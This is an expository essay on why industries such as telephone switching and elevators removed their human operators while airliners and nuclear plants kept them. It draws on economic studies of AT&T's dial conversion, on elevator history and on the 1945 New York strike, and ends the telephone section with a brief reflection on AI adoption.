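# Why some industries kept human operators and others removed them

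## What it means to keep or remove an operator

An operator is a person who runs a machine or system while it works, or whose job is to take over when it fails. Over the past century, automatic equipment took on much of what operators did in transport, communications, energy and finance. Some industries removed their operators, while others kept them at their posts, where they watched the equipment do most of their old work.

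Elevators and airliners show the contrast. Stephen R. Nichols, an elevator engineer quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates the first operatorless elevator to 1950. New York City had 35,000 elevator operators that year and 10,000 by 1963, according to a union president's count in Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The occupation has since almost disappeared. Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s but still fly with two pilots.

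Occupations rarely disappear completely. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, followed the 271 occupations of the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, the elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. Far more often, machines take over some of an occupation's tasks, and employment may even grow. Nineteenth-century machinery took over 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose because the cheaper cloth sold so well. But these counts cover whole occupations, and a metro can remove the driver from every train while hiring more station staff. Whether an industry kept its operators depends on whether a person must be at the post for the system to run.

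### Four things an operator supplies

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human used to do it. An operator usually performs several functions, and a machine can take over one and leave the others to the operator.

An operator can have four roles. The first is doing the task, such as steering, connecting calls or opening doors. The second is acting as fallback, taking over when the automatic system fails or meets a case its designers did not plan for. The third is holding authority, the recognised power to start, stop or overrule the system. The fourth is answering for the result, by explaining it and by bearing the blame or the loss when it goes wrong.

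Automatic landing relieves pilots only of the task of landing the plane. On a foggy approach, the autopilot follows radio beams to the runway, raises the nose just before touchdown and puts the wheels on the ground. The pilots remain the fallback, since they watch their instruments and can break off the landing. They also keep authority and responsibility. The US federal regulation *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, published online in the eCFR, makes the captain "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. It also lets the captain depart from other flight rules as far as an emergency demands, a power pilots need to be useful as a fallback.

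In an elevator without an operator, other people and equipment perform all four of the operator's functions. Control circuits drive the car and level it with the floor. Passengers choose where it goes by pressing a button. If the car gets stuck, they can reach someone outside by alarm or telephone. The owner and the maintenance firm are responsible for injuries.

Sometimes the work moves to the customer. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond recounts that Bell telephone managers disliked automatic switching partly because callers would have to dial for themselves. By the FAA's definition, the machine automated connecting the call, but the caller took over entering the number from the operator. Bessen likewise does not count airline ticket kiosks as automation, because they shift work to the customer.

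Other writers divide the role differently. Paul Scharre, writing about weapons, splits it into essential operator, moral agent and fail-safe. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a law article that cites him, list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person in an automated process. The reasons include correcting errors and taking over in an emergency, but also carrying liability, slowing the process down and preserving a job. The three complain that policymakers seldom say which of these they want, so nobody can tell whether the person is any use. The reason for posting someone can differ from what that person contributes. A rule may put someone in charge to carry the liability even though they lack the time or information to change anything, which makes them a nominal operator.

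### Four senses of "feasible"

Anyone who says that an industry kept its operators although machines could have replaced them is claiming that automation was feasible. That word covers four conditions:

- Automation has been shown to work when a machine has done the job somewhere in practice.
- It is able to be certified when its makers can prove to a regulator that it meets the safety standard.
- It is profitable when the firm that would have to pay for it gains by it.
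- It is permitted when no law, licence condition or labour agreement stands in the way.

A technology's invention, first adoption and full adoption can be decades apart. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) dates the invention of mechanical telephone switching to March 1889. Its inventor, Almon Strowger, offered it to the Bell System, which according to the Richmond Fed did not reply. AT&T, Bell's parent company, installed its first dial telephones in November 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in June 1978. Over half of the network's mechanisation took place between 1920 and 1940, according to *Answering the Call of Automation*.

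By the end of those two decades, machines had replaced operators in more than half of the US telephone network. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the slow conversion of the rest to cost, since automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. It therefore became profitable one exchange at a time, as towns grew and the equipment improved.

Certification can hold back a change whose parts already work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one airline pilot flies the cruise while the other rests. It concluded that, with current cockpits, a level of safety equal to that of two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). EASA did not show that eMCO is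 more dangerous, but when a change must be shown to be equally safe, a lack of proof is enough to stop it.

Permission can also be granted early and later withdrawn. For 40 years an FAA exemption let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The jets had not changed when the FAA withdrew the exemption in September 2026, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules (Godlewski 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Within a month the agency's head was backing a search for alternatives. One candidate is a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an aircraft's certified design (Daleo 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

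What needs explaining depends on what a writer means by "feasible". If it means that machines can land an airliner, the presence of two pilots is puzzling. If it means that someone can prove one pilot is as safe as two, there is little left to explain. If it means "permitted", the argument is circular, because rules explain both why operators stayed and why automation was not feasible.

### Levels of automation

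Many arrangements lie between a person doing everything and a machine doing everything. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, sets out a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a set time. From level 7 it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

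For an operator, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. At level 5 the machine waits for the operator's approval, but at level 6 it proceeds unless the operator vetoes the action in time, even if the operator is asleep. The operator loses some authority, although the same person may sit at the same screen. How much authority remains depends on the length of the veto period and on whether anyone can understand the situation within it, which is hard for a person who has only been watching.

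A single number is too coarse to describe how automated a whole system is. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In an automatic landing, the machine carries out nearly all of the action, while the pilots still largely decide whether to continue or break off. Railways use a separate scale, the grades of automation (GoA), which runs up to trains with no staff aboard.

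Full automation is a stricter condition than a high level of automation at one stage, because it requires that no person has to act in real time, either in routine operation or in an emergency. None of these scales defines who is accountable for the result.

### Inferring causes from a few industries

The main cases are eleven groups of operators. The first date in each row marks a working system or an early milestone, often for only part of the job.

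| Operators | Automation shown to work | When operators left | Who remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone switchboards | 1889, mechanical switch invented | 1919–1978 at AT&T | Technicians; callers dial |
| Elevators | 1950, first operatorless elevator | Mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s | Mechanics and remote help |
| Trading floors | 1977, computerised trading in Toronto | From 1986 in London; most Chicago futures pits in 2015 | Traders at screens, a few on floors |
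| Refineries and other process plants | 1959, computer control at a Texas refinery | Still present | Control-room and field operators |
| Nuclear plants | 1950s, automatic shutdown only | Still present | Licensed control-room operators |
| Flight engineers | Mid-1960s, jets designed for two pilots | From the 1980s, as older aircraft retired | Two pilots |
| Airline pilots | 1965, automatic landing with passengers | Still present | Two pilots, more on long flights |
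| Metro drivers | 1981, unattended trains in Kobe | On some lines since 1981 | Control-room and roving staff; drivers elsewhere |
| Mainline train drivers | 2018, driverless ore trains in Australia | On few lines outside mining | Drivers |
| Mine truck drivers | 2008, commercial driverless fleets | Mine by mine since 2008 | Remote controllers and maintenance crews |
| Container port workers | 1993, automated terminal in Rotterdam | In part, at some terminals | Crane operators, often remote, and cargo lashers |

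The age of the technology does little to explain why some industries removed operators and others kept them. New York lost some 70% of its elevator operators within 13 years of the first operatorless elevator. Automatic landing is more than 60 years old, but it has not led airlines to remove a pilot from the cockpit.

A better test compares cases that had the same technology but different outcomes. Political scientists call this paired comparison, and one version of it goes back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill. If two cases differ in only one respect, and only one of them shows the outcome, that difference is at least part of the cause. Flight engineers and pilots are a rough pair, since they shared a cockpit, an employer and a regulator, but airlines removed only the engineers. AT&T's large and small exchanges are a closer pair. They belonged to the same firm, which had ample capital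 and its own switch factories, yet it automated the large ones long before the small ones. Feigenbaum and Gross can therefore set aside a shortage of money or knowledge as an explanation and look at market size.

Whole industries never match so closely, and the combinations of possible causes soon outnumber the cases. *Paired comparisons* (2008) calculates that five causes, each either present or absent, make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and an investigator might have to observe every one. Cost, speed, safety rules, accidents, unions, public trust and liability could all affect whether an industry keeps its operators. These seven causes make 2⁷ = 128 combinations, but the table has only eleven rows. Mill himself discussed the limits of his methods, though the political scientist Erica Simmons notes that scholars often fail to mention this. A comparison can still disprove a claim that is too strong.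 For example, a single driverless metro in a city with powerful transport unions would show that unions do not always keep drivers in the cab. Beyond that, the evidence has to come from within each case, from who decided, when, and what reasons they gave at the time.

Studying only memorable cases can suggest a false cause, as Geddes (1990) showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had concluded that repressing organised labour helped growth because five fast-growing economies, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, had all done it. When Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries, the relationship disappeared. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope ran slightly in the direction opposite to the one they expected. Someone who studied only airliners and nuclear plants could make the same mistake by concluding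 that industries keep operators where one accident can kill many people, because they would miss driverless metros, which also carry crowds.

Choosing cases at random doesn't help when there are so few. Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that a very small random sample is likely to cause serious problems of its own. It is safer to deliberately choose both industries that removed operators and industries that kept them, including unremarkable ones.

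The other danger is explaining an outcome with judgments formed after it was known. Before Bell mechanised its switchboards, its managers valued operators for a flexibility and intelligence that they thought no machine could duplicate, though the work now looks like simple repetition that a machine was bound to take over. Forecasts also erred in the other direction. Feigenbaum and Gross quote a prediction from congressional hearings around 1940 that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years"; it took almost four decades more. An explanation such as "the pilot's job was too complex" is useful only if we can compare the complexity of the pilot's and the switchboard operator's jobs on the same scale, using evidence that predates the outcome.

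## Telephone switchboards and the work that depended on them

AT&T closed its last manual exchange almost nine decades after the invention of the mechanical switch in 1889. Telephone switching looks like an ideal case for rapid automation, since operators spent their days plugging wires into a board. If complex jobs resist automation, simple ones like this ought to disappear quickly, because firms will buy a machine that does the same narrow task for less than an operator's wages.

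The number of operators grew during the first decade of conversion to dial service. Census counts in *Answering the Call of Automation* show about 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when 32% of Bell telephones had dial service. By 1940 that share had reached 60%, but the industry still employed 153,000 operators. Another 41,000 worked private switchboards at places such as hotels, hospitals and large firms.

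### What an operator did on a call

Every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at a local exchange, which typically served up to 10,000 subscribers. A small lamp showed that a caller was waiting. An operator at the "A" board answered and asked whom the caller wanted. On some boards she could complete a local call herself, but usually she passed it to an operator at the "B" board, who rang the other telephone and joined the lines. Some calls also went through a "tandem" operator, who helped route them to the right exchange. At busy times an A operator connected 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000.

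The A operator also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the billing ticket. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance connections, or helped callers who had reached a wrong number or had a faulty line.

Strowger's switch automated only one part of the operator's job, connecting the call. Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, reportedly invented it because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was diverting his calls. In the system that grew out of his invention, dialing a digit sent electrical pulses down the line, which moved a selector at the exchange to the position for that digit. Further digits moved further selectors until a circuit joined the two telephones.

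Automatic equipment at first did not connect calls as well as operators did. AT&T tested it in the early 1900s and found, according to an internal history that Feigenbaum and Gross quote, that it "did not permit any material savings or better service than manual". AT&T's engineers studied other companies' Strowger exchanges in 1904 and ran tests almost continuously from 1907, but the equipment took about another decade to match operators on speed and errors. In 1917 the engineering department recommended automatic switching for large cities with several exchanges, where it expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. It recommended keeping manual switching in smaller cities with a single exchange.

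A machine may be able to do a task decades before a company expects to profit from using it. Automatic switching had worked in at least one place since the 1890s, but AT&T did not expect it to be profitable until about 1917, and then only in some places.

### Why large cities came first

A network with n subscribers allows n(n − 1)/2 different connections, because each subscriber can reach n − 1 others and each pair counts once. A thousand subscribers allow about 500,000 connections, 10,000 allow about 50 million, and 45,000 allow more than a billion.

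Most pairs of telephone subscribers never speak, and the number of calls depends on how often people telephone. But each call was harder to connect in a large city, where operators had to reach more positions on the board and learn more exchange names, and more operators handled each call. In a small town, one operator could do nearly everything. The cost of serving each subscriber therefore rises as the network grows, which economists call a diseconomy of scale.

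Feigenbaum and Gross build this into a simple cost model. Suppose manual switching costs c for each possible connection, so that the total is roughly cn²/2. Automatic switching lowers c to c′ but requires a fixed investment F. It pays when

(c − c′)n²/2 > F, or n > √(2F/(c − c′)).

A city with ten times as many subscribers therefore saves about a hundred times as much. The formula also explains why small towns waited so long to automate. Engineers must quadruple the saving per connection or cut the fixed cost to a quarter to halve the size at which automation pays for itself.

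AT&T had kept no complete list of when each city converted, so to test the link with size, the two economists combined a company record of large cities with reports from more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They found 688 cities that had some dial service by April 1940, then matched cities to census data. Among the 50 largest cities in their sample, 98% had at least begun converting by 1940, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Cities that first got dial service in 1921–1925 averaged 117,000 adults in 1910, compared with 9,000 for those that got it in 1936–1940. Santa Catalina Island, home of the last manual exchange, had about 2,000 people.

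This is good evidence that size mattered, but weaker evidence that costs rose with the square of the network's size. Large cities would also have converted first if savings had grown only in proportion to the number of subscribers, because they could spread the fixed cost over more people. Nationally, the telephone industry employed 15.5 people per million calls in 1902 and 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T installed its first dial telephones. Steeply rising labour costs would suggest an increase instead, although an average over all workers and exchanges could mask an increase in the biggest cities.

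Population accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in which cities converted before 1940. Some of the earliest Strowger exchanges were in rural areas, where independent companies struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock because they had too few calls to pay a night operator. The automatic exchange let these companies provide night service without one.

### An integral task

Scale explains why small towns automated later than cities, but AT&T was slow to start even in the cities. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this partly to switching being an "integral task", one that interacts with all the other tasks in a business. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, bills and prices assuming that an operator would handle each call.

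In a city with several exchanges, callers asked the operator for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. A dial with ten positions could not accept a name, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits to let callers dial a three-character prefix for the exchange.

Other changes reached into almost every department:

- Customers needed new handsets and directories, and had to learn to dial. The company taught them through newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations in person.
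- Exchanges needed new wiring, sometimes new buildings, and special switchboards to link manual and automatic equipment.
- Staff had to find other ways to monitor calls, help callers and handle emergencies.
- Accountants had to deal with a business that spent less on wages and more on equipment, while regulators had to approve any change in prices.

A conversion usually took two or three years to prepare, but the changeover took only minutes. Technicians cut the wires to the manual boards, typically at midnight on a Saturday, and connected the lines to the automatic equipment.

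Feigenbaum and Gross use a second model to show how such ties can block a machine that would save money on its own task. Suppose a telephone company has several activities, such as billing and information, and each combines a task of its own with switching. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost by α/2. If both tasks use the same method, whether manual or automatic, the cost falls by a further β. Starting from a cost of 1, each activity then costs:

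| What the company automates | Cost per activity | Example with α = 0.20, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | 0.85 |
| Switching only | 1 − α/2 | 0.90 |
| Everything | 1 − α − β | 0.65 |

The values in the last column are illustrative. With these values, automating switching alone raises costs because the company loses more from the mismatch than it saves with the machine. Whenever β is greater than α/2, automating switching alone does not pay even if the equipment is free. Automating everything may pay, but the company must invest in every activity.

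The two economists used employment records to compare cities of up to 100,000 people before and after conversion, with cities without dial as a control group. The number of women working as operators fell by about 36%, less than the 70–80% AT&T had forecast for large cities. People still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and this more difficult work went to older and more experienced operators. Telephone companies meanwhile employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers.

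These figures support the claim that switching was tied to the rest of the business, but they do not show how much delay those ties caused. AT&T had another good reason to wait between 1889 and 1917, because its own tests found the machines no better than people. The archives do not distinguish the effects of the two causes. Feigenbaum and Gross also address a simpler version of their explanation, in which the only obstacle was that operators also timed calls and wrote tickets. Other workers took over those duties after conversion, so the company could separate them from switching.

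### Rival explanations

AT&T was a monopoly with few competitors, and regulators limited its return on capital. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this form of regulation encouraged the company to invest in machines, even though these conditions might have made it slow to cut costs. They reason that AT&T could use the expense to justify higher rates. Newspapers often reported rate increases alongside new dial service. If regulators fixed the company's profit margin, it could earn more only by adding subscribers, and crowded switchboards made that difficult.

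The two economists also compare the United States with Britain and Australia. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia's changeover lasted from 1912 to 1991. Because both countries regulated telephones differently from the United States, American rules are unlikely to explain the delay. The comparison is less useful for judging the effect of monopoly, because state postal organisations ran the service in both countries. Competition might have pushed AT&T to move faster, or it might have split each city among several companies, leaving each with too few subscribers to justify the equipment. The economists think the second outcome more likely but have no competitive market for comparison.

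Labour supply explains why AT&T automated better than it explains why automation took so long. Company records contain complaints about scarce operators and rising wages, and turnover reached 40% a year. According to a 1930 memo, continued growth would soon require most of the young women in American cities. AT&T had made the shortage worse through its hiring rules, including its refusal to employ Black operators until after 1940. Cities where more young women had jobs were no more likely to convert, but operators' share of young women's employment was rising quickly before conversion. This suggests that the shortage came more from AT&T's own growth than from competition with other employers.

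Unions did not visibly slow the switch to dial service. *Answering the Call of Automation* finds that cities whose operators had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940, after allowing for size and other characteristics. Past strikes made no clear difference. This is a weak test of union power, because company-run unions had replaced the independent ones by the early 1920s. Ports, where dockworkers negotiated protection for their jobs, are a stronger test.

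The public protested loudly against the conversion to dial telephones. Newspapers reported the job losses at each conversion, and union representatives confronted AT&T executives at congressional hearings. Many customers, including some senators, resented having to do an operator's work. In May 1930 the US Senate passed a resolution, sponsored by Carter Glass of Virginia, ordering the telephone company to replace every dial telephone in Senate offices within 30 days. Some younger senators preferred dialling, and the Senate finally accepted telephones that worked both ways, so that Glass could still place his calls through an operator.

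Glass and his allies complained about inconvenience, whereas nervous elevator passengers worried about their safety. The telephone company could address the complaint with a special telephone and keep converting exchanges to dial. Dial's share of the Bell network nearly doubled in the ten years after the resolution. Feigenbaum and Gross describe the opposition but don't measure its effect, so protest may still have delayed conversion in some towns.

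The Depression and wartime copper shortages each interrupted conversion for some years, but neither lasted long enough to explain why it took six decades.

### What happened to the operators

Regional managers decided when to convert to dial service, and similar towns sometimes converted many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a manufacturing town of similar size ten miles away, got it in March 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross use such differences to estimate how conversion affected operators and the young women who might have become operators after them.

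Tracing women was difficult because most changed their surnames when they married. The two economists used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to follow some 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not converted, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, women whose exchanges had converted were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be operators in the telephone industry. Few had moved to private switchboards or other telephone jobs. Women who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger women was smaller and less certain. Former operators who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation if their exchange had converted.

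The next generation adjusted more easily. After a city converted, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80%, which removed about 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Their overall employment rate did not detectably change. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Women aged 16 to 20 were more likely to work in restaurants, which paid less. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

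The estimate for overall employment is centred on zero, but its 95% confidence interval includes a fall as large as the number of operator jobs lost. The wage data are even less precise, and a change of 10% in either direction is possible. Local conditions also mattered, since employment fell after conversion in the cities that the Depression hit hardest.

These results make the operators' opposition easy to understand. The women who had committed most to the job suffered most of the harm, even though those who came after them found work locally. High turnover probably made conversion easier for AT&T, because many operators would have left within a year or two anyway.

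### From switchboards to AI

Feigenbaum and Gross draw lessons from the telephone case for some uses of artificial intelligence. Writing between 2021 and 2023, they observed that AI had spread fairly quickly in narrow uses, such as detecting financial fraud, and more slowly in work such as drug discovery, where one task affects many others. They suggest that firms will often have to redesign whole systems before AI has its full effect. Their comment that no sweeping wave of automation had yet arrived may be out of date, but their argument about connected tasks does not depend on it.

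The two economists find similar patterns elsewhere. When the US tax authority began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it also introduced new taxpayer numbers and moved work between offices. Shops that adopted barcode scanners needed new inventory software and suppliers who would print the codes. These examples make the idea plausible, but the economists chose them because they fit. Testing the idea properly would also require looking for integral tasks that firms automated quickly. AT&T was unusual because it was the country's largest employer and sold a service that became more complicated with every new subscriber.

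*Answering the Call of Automation*, a paper by two economists, is cautiously optimistic about future workers. When a town converted to automatic switching, its telephone operators lost their work almost overnight. The paper argues that most occupations now at risk will probably change more slowly, giving young people time to choose other careers. That forecast dates from 2024, and telephone history cannot tell us how fast AI will spread. The paper also notes that operators were mostly young white women, who may have had more alternatives than other women of the time.

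How well telephone switching compares with AI depends on how much else must change when a machine replaces a person. Strowger's switch could not process spoken requests, so AT&T had to replace handsets, rewrite directories and retrain its customers. A machine that could handle speech as an operator did would have avoided much of that work. The telephone case is therefore a weaker guide to AI systems that can use the same speech, documents and software as the people they replace.

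## Elevators and public trust in unattended machines

Dialling a telephone was at worst a nuisance, but an elevator without an operator carried people up a shaft in a closed car. Passengers' fear is a popular explanation for why elevator operators lasted so long. In *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Henn presented the story as a lesson for makers of self-driving cars. According to Henn, engineers had built a driverless elevator by 1900, but people hated it. After a strike by operators paralysed New York in 1945, building owners demanded a change, and manufacturers finally won passengers over with advertisements, a recorded voice and a red stop button.

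The elevator of 1900 could do the operator's job only in small, quiet buildings. The history of elevators is therefore weak evidence that public distrust can keep operators at work for half a century after a machine could replace them.

### The push-button elevator of 1900

Inventors began patenting electric push-button controls for elevators in 1886. With the earliest ones, the rider had to hold a button down until the car reached the right floor. Andrew Coyle of Washington, D.C., improved on this in 1891 with a design that had one button for each floor, a call button at every landing, and a switch under the car's floor. The rider's weight on the switch disabled the landing buttons, so nobody else could call the car away. The architectural historian Lee Gray notes in his Elevator World series, *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, that the switch also limited the elevator to one passenger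 or group at a time.

Otis, the most prominent elevator company, sold an automatic elevator for private houses from 1898. A chain from the motor turned a drum in step with the car, and electrical contacts on the drum stopped the car at the chosen floor. The rider did everything else, which Gray breaks into eight steps in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*: calling the car, opening the doors, entering, closing the doors, pressing a button, opening the doors again, leaving and closing them. The car could not move with a door open, so a passenger who forgot to close one could put the elevator out of service. The car stopped level with the floor reliably only at low speeds.

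These limits were tolerable in a household but not in an office tower, where a car that answered one call at a time could not keep up. Popular Science reported in 1931 that planners of the Empire State Building expected to bring about 15,000 people to the ground floor between 5 and 5:30 p.m. That is about 260 people for each of the 58 main elevators, or 17 every two minutes.

In 1902 a committee of the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia scientific society, recommended a medal for Otis's home elevator. In a report quoted by Elevator World, the committee explained that elevators in busy public buildings were comparatively simple to design because an attendant could use judgment. It was harder to design a machine for unskilled riders with nobody nearby to correct their mistakes.

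Some people rode alone in these early elevators, in houses and small apartment buildings, so not everyone feared them. This is only weak evidence about the wider public, since a family that bought an elevator had already decided to trust it.

### Automatic elevators with operators inside

During the 1920s, machines took over most of the skilled work in large buildings while the operators stayed in the cars.

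| Control system | What the machine did | What people in the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control | Moved the car | Operator started it, stopped it level with the floor and worked the doors |
| Push-button, 1890s | Went to one chosen floor and stopped | Passenger pressed a button and worked the doors |
| Signal control, mid-1920s | Stopped at every requested floor and levelled the car | Operator pressed floor buttons, closed the doors and started the car |
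| Collective control, mid-1920s | Answered many calls in order of travel and levelled the car | Passengers pressed buttons and worked the doors |
| Automatic group control, 1950 | Also worked the doors and coordinated several cars | Passengers pressed buttons |

Automatic levelling came first. As the car neared a landing, the main motor cut out and a smaller one brought it slowly into line with the floor. In 1925, Otis engineers filed patents for a system that stored calls. Two steel tapes attached to the car drove a selector in the machine room, which tracked the car's position and stopped it wherever someone had pressed a button.

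One version kept an operator, who could skip floors when the car was full, reverse the car between floors, or, in a fire, break a glass cover and run it with the doors open. Elevator World interprets the crowded control panel as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator from large, fast elevators, so the caution came from engineers before the public had any say.

The same team designed a version without an operator. A car going down from the eighth floor would stop at the fifth and third if people were waiting there, so strangers could share a ride. Passengers still had to open and close the doors. Power doors were available by the mid-1920s, but Gray suggests that manufacturers may have thought them unsafe with no operator to watch them. Owners mostly installed these elevators in apartment houses. Some busier buildings had a "dual control" switch, which let an operator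 run the car at rush hours and passengers run it the rest of the day.

Automatic elevators already offered attractive savings in the 1920s. In 1927 J. G. Morgan of Otis told a convention of building owners that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. Morgan was selling elevators, but $1,000 per operator is a modest and believable figure. An architecture magazine had pointed to another advantage in 1926, writing that an automatic elevator "never loafs in the hallways".

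New York's safety rules also came to favour automatic controls. The city's 1911 building code limited elevators to 700 feet per minute, about 8 miles per hour, based on what human operators could handle. The Empire State Building's architects wanted speeds of up to 1,200 feet per minute because the top floors would have been almost unusable otherwise. According to ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* (2021), engineers on the national elevator code committee joined city officials in a campaign to show that automatic controls made higher speeds safe. The new code could not be ready before the building opened in 1931, so Otis installed fast elevators, ran them at the legal limit, and planned to adjust 54 of them once the rule changed.

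The main elevators in the Empire State Building started, stopped, levelled and worked their doors automatically. In 1963 the building still employed 100 operators.

### Dispatching, crowding and doors

Buildings kept elevator operators partly because someone had to coordinate the cars. Gray told the journalist Jacob Goldstein in *What Elevators Teach Us About Technology, Design, and Human Behavior* (2024) that this kept operators in place until the 1950s. In a large building, a "starter" in the lobby used hand signals or lights to send operators where the crowds were, and automating a single elevator did not replace that coordination.

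In 1950, Otis offered a system that did both. The first office building to use it was the Atlantic Refining Company's in Dallas, followed a few months later by the California Company Building in New Orleans. When one car left the ground floor, another started down from the top to replace it (Southeastern Architectural Archive, 2011). A later installation in Evanston, Illinois, favoured upward trips in the morning and downward trips at closing time. According to Time's *Goods & Services*, Otis said the system made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time and cost only 2½% more than elevators with operators.

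That was a sales claim, and some of the company's staff doubted it. In a patent filed in May 1950, Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, called operatorless elevators impractical in offices with heavy traffic. He proposed moving the operators to a console in the lobby, where they would watch each car by television, ask passengers for their floors and press the buttons remotely.

Shirley had a point, because operators also managed people. Otis had advertised that busy buildings needed full-time attendants to prevent overcrowding and keep passengers moving at each stop. Engineers had to find substitutes for these judgments. Charles Lerch, a former Otis employee, patented a floor of spring-mounted panels that sensed the remaining standing room, so a full car would skip further calls. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* also describes Lerch's warning light,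 which told people on the landing to let others out first. From 1955 the national code required passenger elevators to withstand a 25% overload, because no operator was there to turn people away. By 1960 Otis was advertising doors that sensed a passenger and reversed before touching them.

Owners of existing buildings had to pay for new equipment, while developers of new ones paid only the small extra cost of automatic elevators. The Empire State Building began its conversion in December 1963. According to Realtime 1960s, management expected to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators, dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years. That would require saving at least $400,000 a year, or about $6,150 for each operator dismissed. Owners with smaller payrolls or newer equipment had less reason to convert quickly.

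There had also been few new offices to try the technology in. Almost no offices had been built in New Orleans for two decades before the building went up, and the Second World War had halted most elevator development.

### The 1945 strike

The strike began on 24 September 1945, when about 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters and other workers in New York's commercial buildings walked out. Freeman, in *Working Class New York*, estimates that more than 1.5 million people stayed home or milled around the streets for a week. Garment workers refused to cross the picket lines, and others could not or would not climb dozens of flights of stairs. After five days Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, whose terms favoured the strikers. Henn reports $100 million in lost taxes, but Freeman gives that figure as the loss to the whole economy. Federal tax collections fell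 by $8 million a day.

A strike like this gave owners a reason to want elevators that ran without operators, and higher wages would have strengthened it. But in March 1936, more than 10,000 strikers had stopped elevators in New York for 15 days, more than twice as long, and then returned to their cars. Owners had no machine that could replace them in a busy tower. Some owners still wanted operators after 1945. When the Universal Pictures Building opened on Park Avenue in 1947, its electronic call buttons stopped the next car automatically, but Time reported that an operator still worked the doors.

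The first operatorless office elevators appeared in Dallas and New Orleans, and by 1953 manufacturers said that Chicago led the country in installing them. New York still had 35,000 operators five years after the strike. The strike may have made New York owners more willing to buy the equipment once it existed, but Henn quotes no owner who gave the strike as a reason. Employers could also respond to strikes through politics. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the strike, connects it with the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted sympathy strikes and other forms of support between unions.

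Elevator operators could shut down Manhattan, but most of their jobs were gone by 1963. In 1953, a Chicago union local with 4,000 members appealed to tenants, arguing that automatic elevators would not lower their rent and that operators protected them from crime.

### What passengers feared

The best-known evidence of fear is Gray's description of people who stepped into an elevator, saw no operator and stepped out again. In Henn's report, it comes immediately after the invention of the driverless elevator in 1900. Speaking to Goldstein nine years after that report, Gray placed these stories at Lever House, a New York office tower that opened in 1952, and said that people "got over that pretty quickly". In that setting, the stories describe brief surprise at a new kind of building rather than fifty years of refusal.

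Stronger evidence comes from The New Yorker, which reported in 1954 that the public "remains leery of" self-service elevators. The magazine wrote that most elevators going into big new buildings were automatic, but that owners would keep operators in them until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons. Gray quotes the article in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*. The article is a humorous piece about one building, but its author was describing current practice, not trying to explain a fifty-year delay. It suggests that distrust kept some operators employed after the equipment could replace them.

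That delay was probably short. By 1960 builders rarely ordered a new elevator that needed an operator. Discomfort on a first ride is a poor predictor of what people will accept after a year of daily use, and the same caution applies to surveys about pilotless aircraft.

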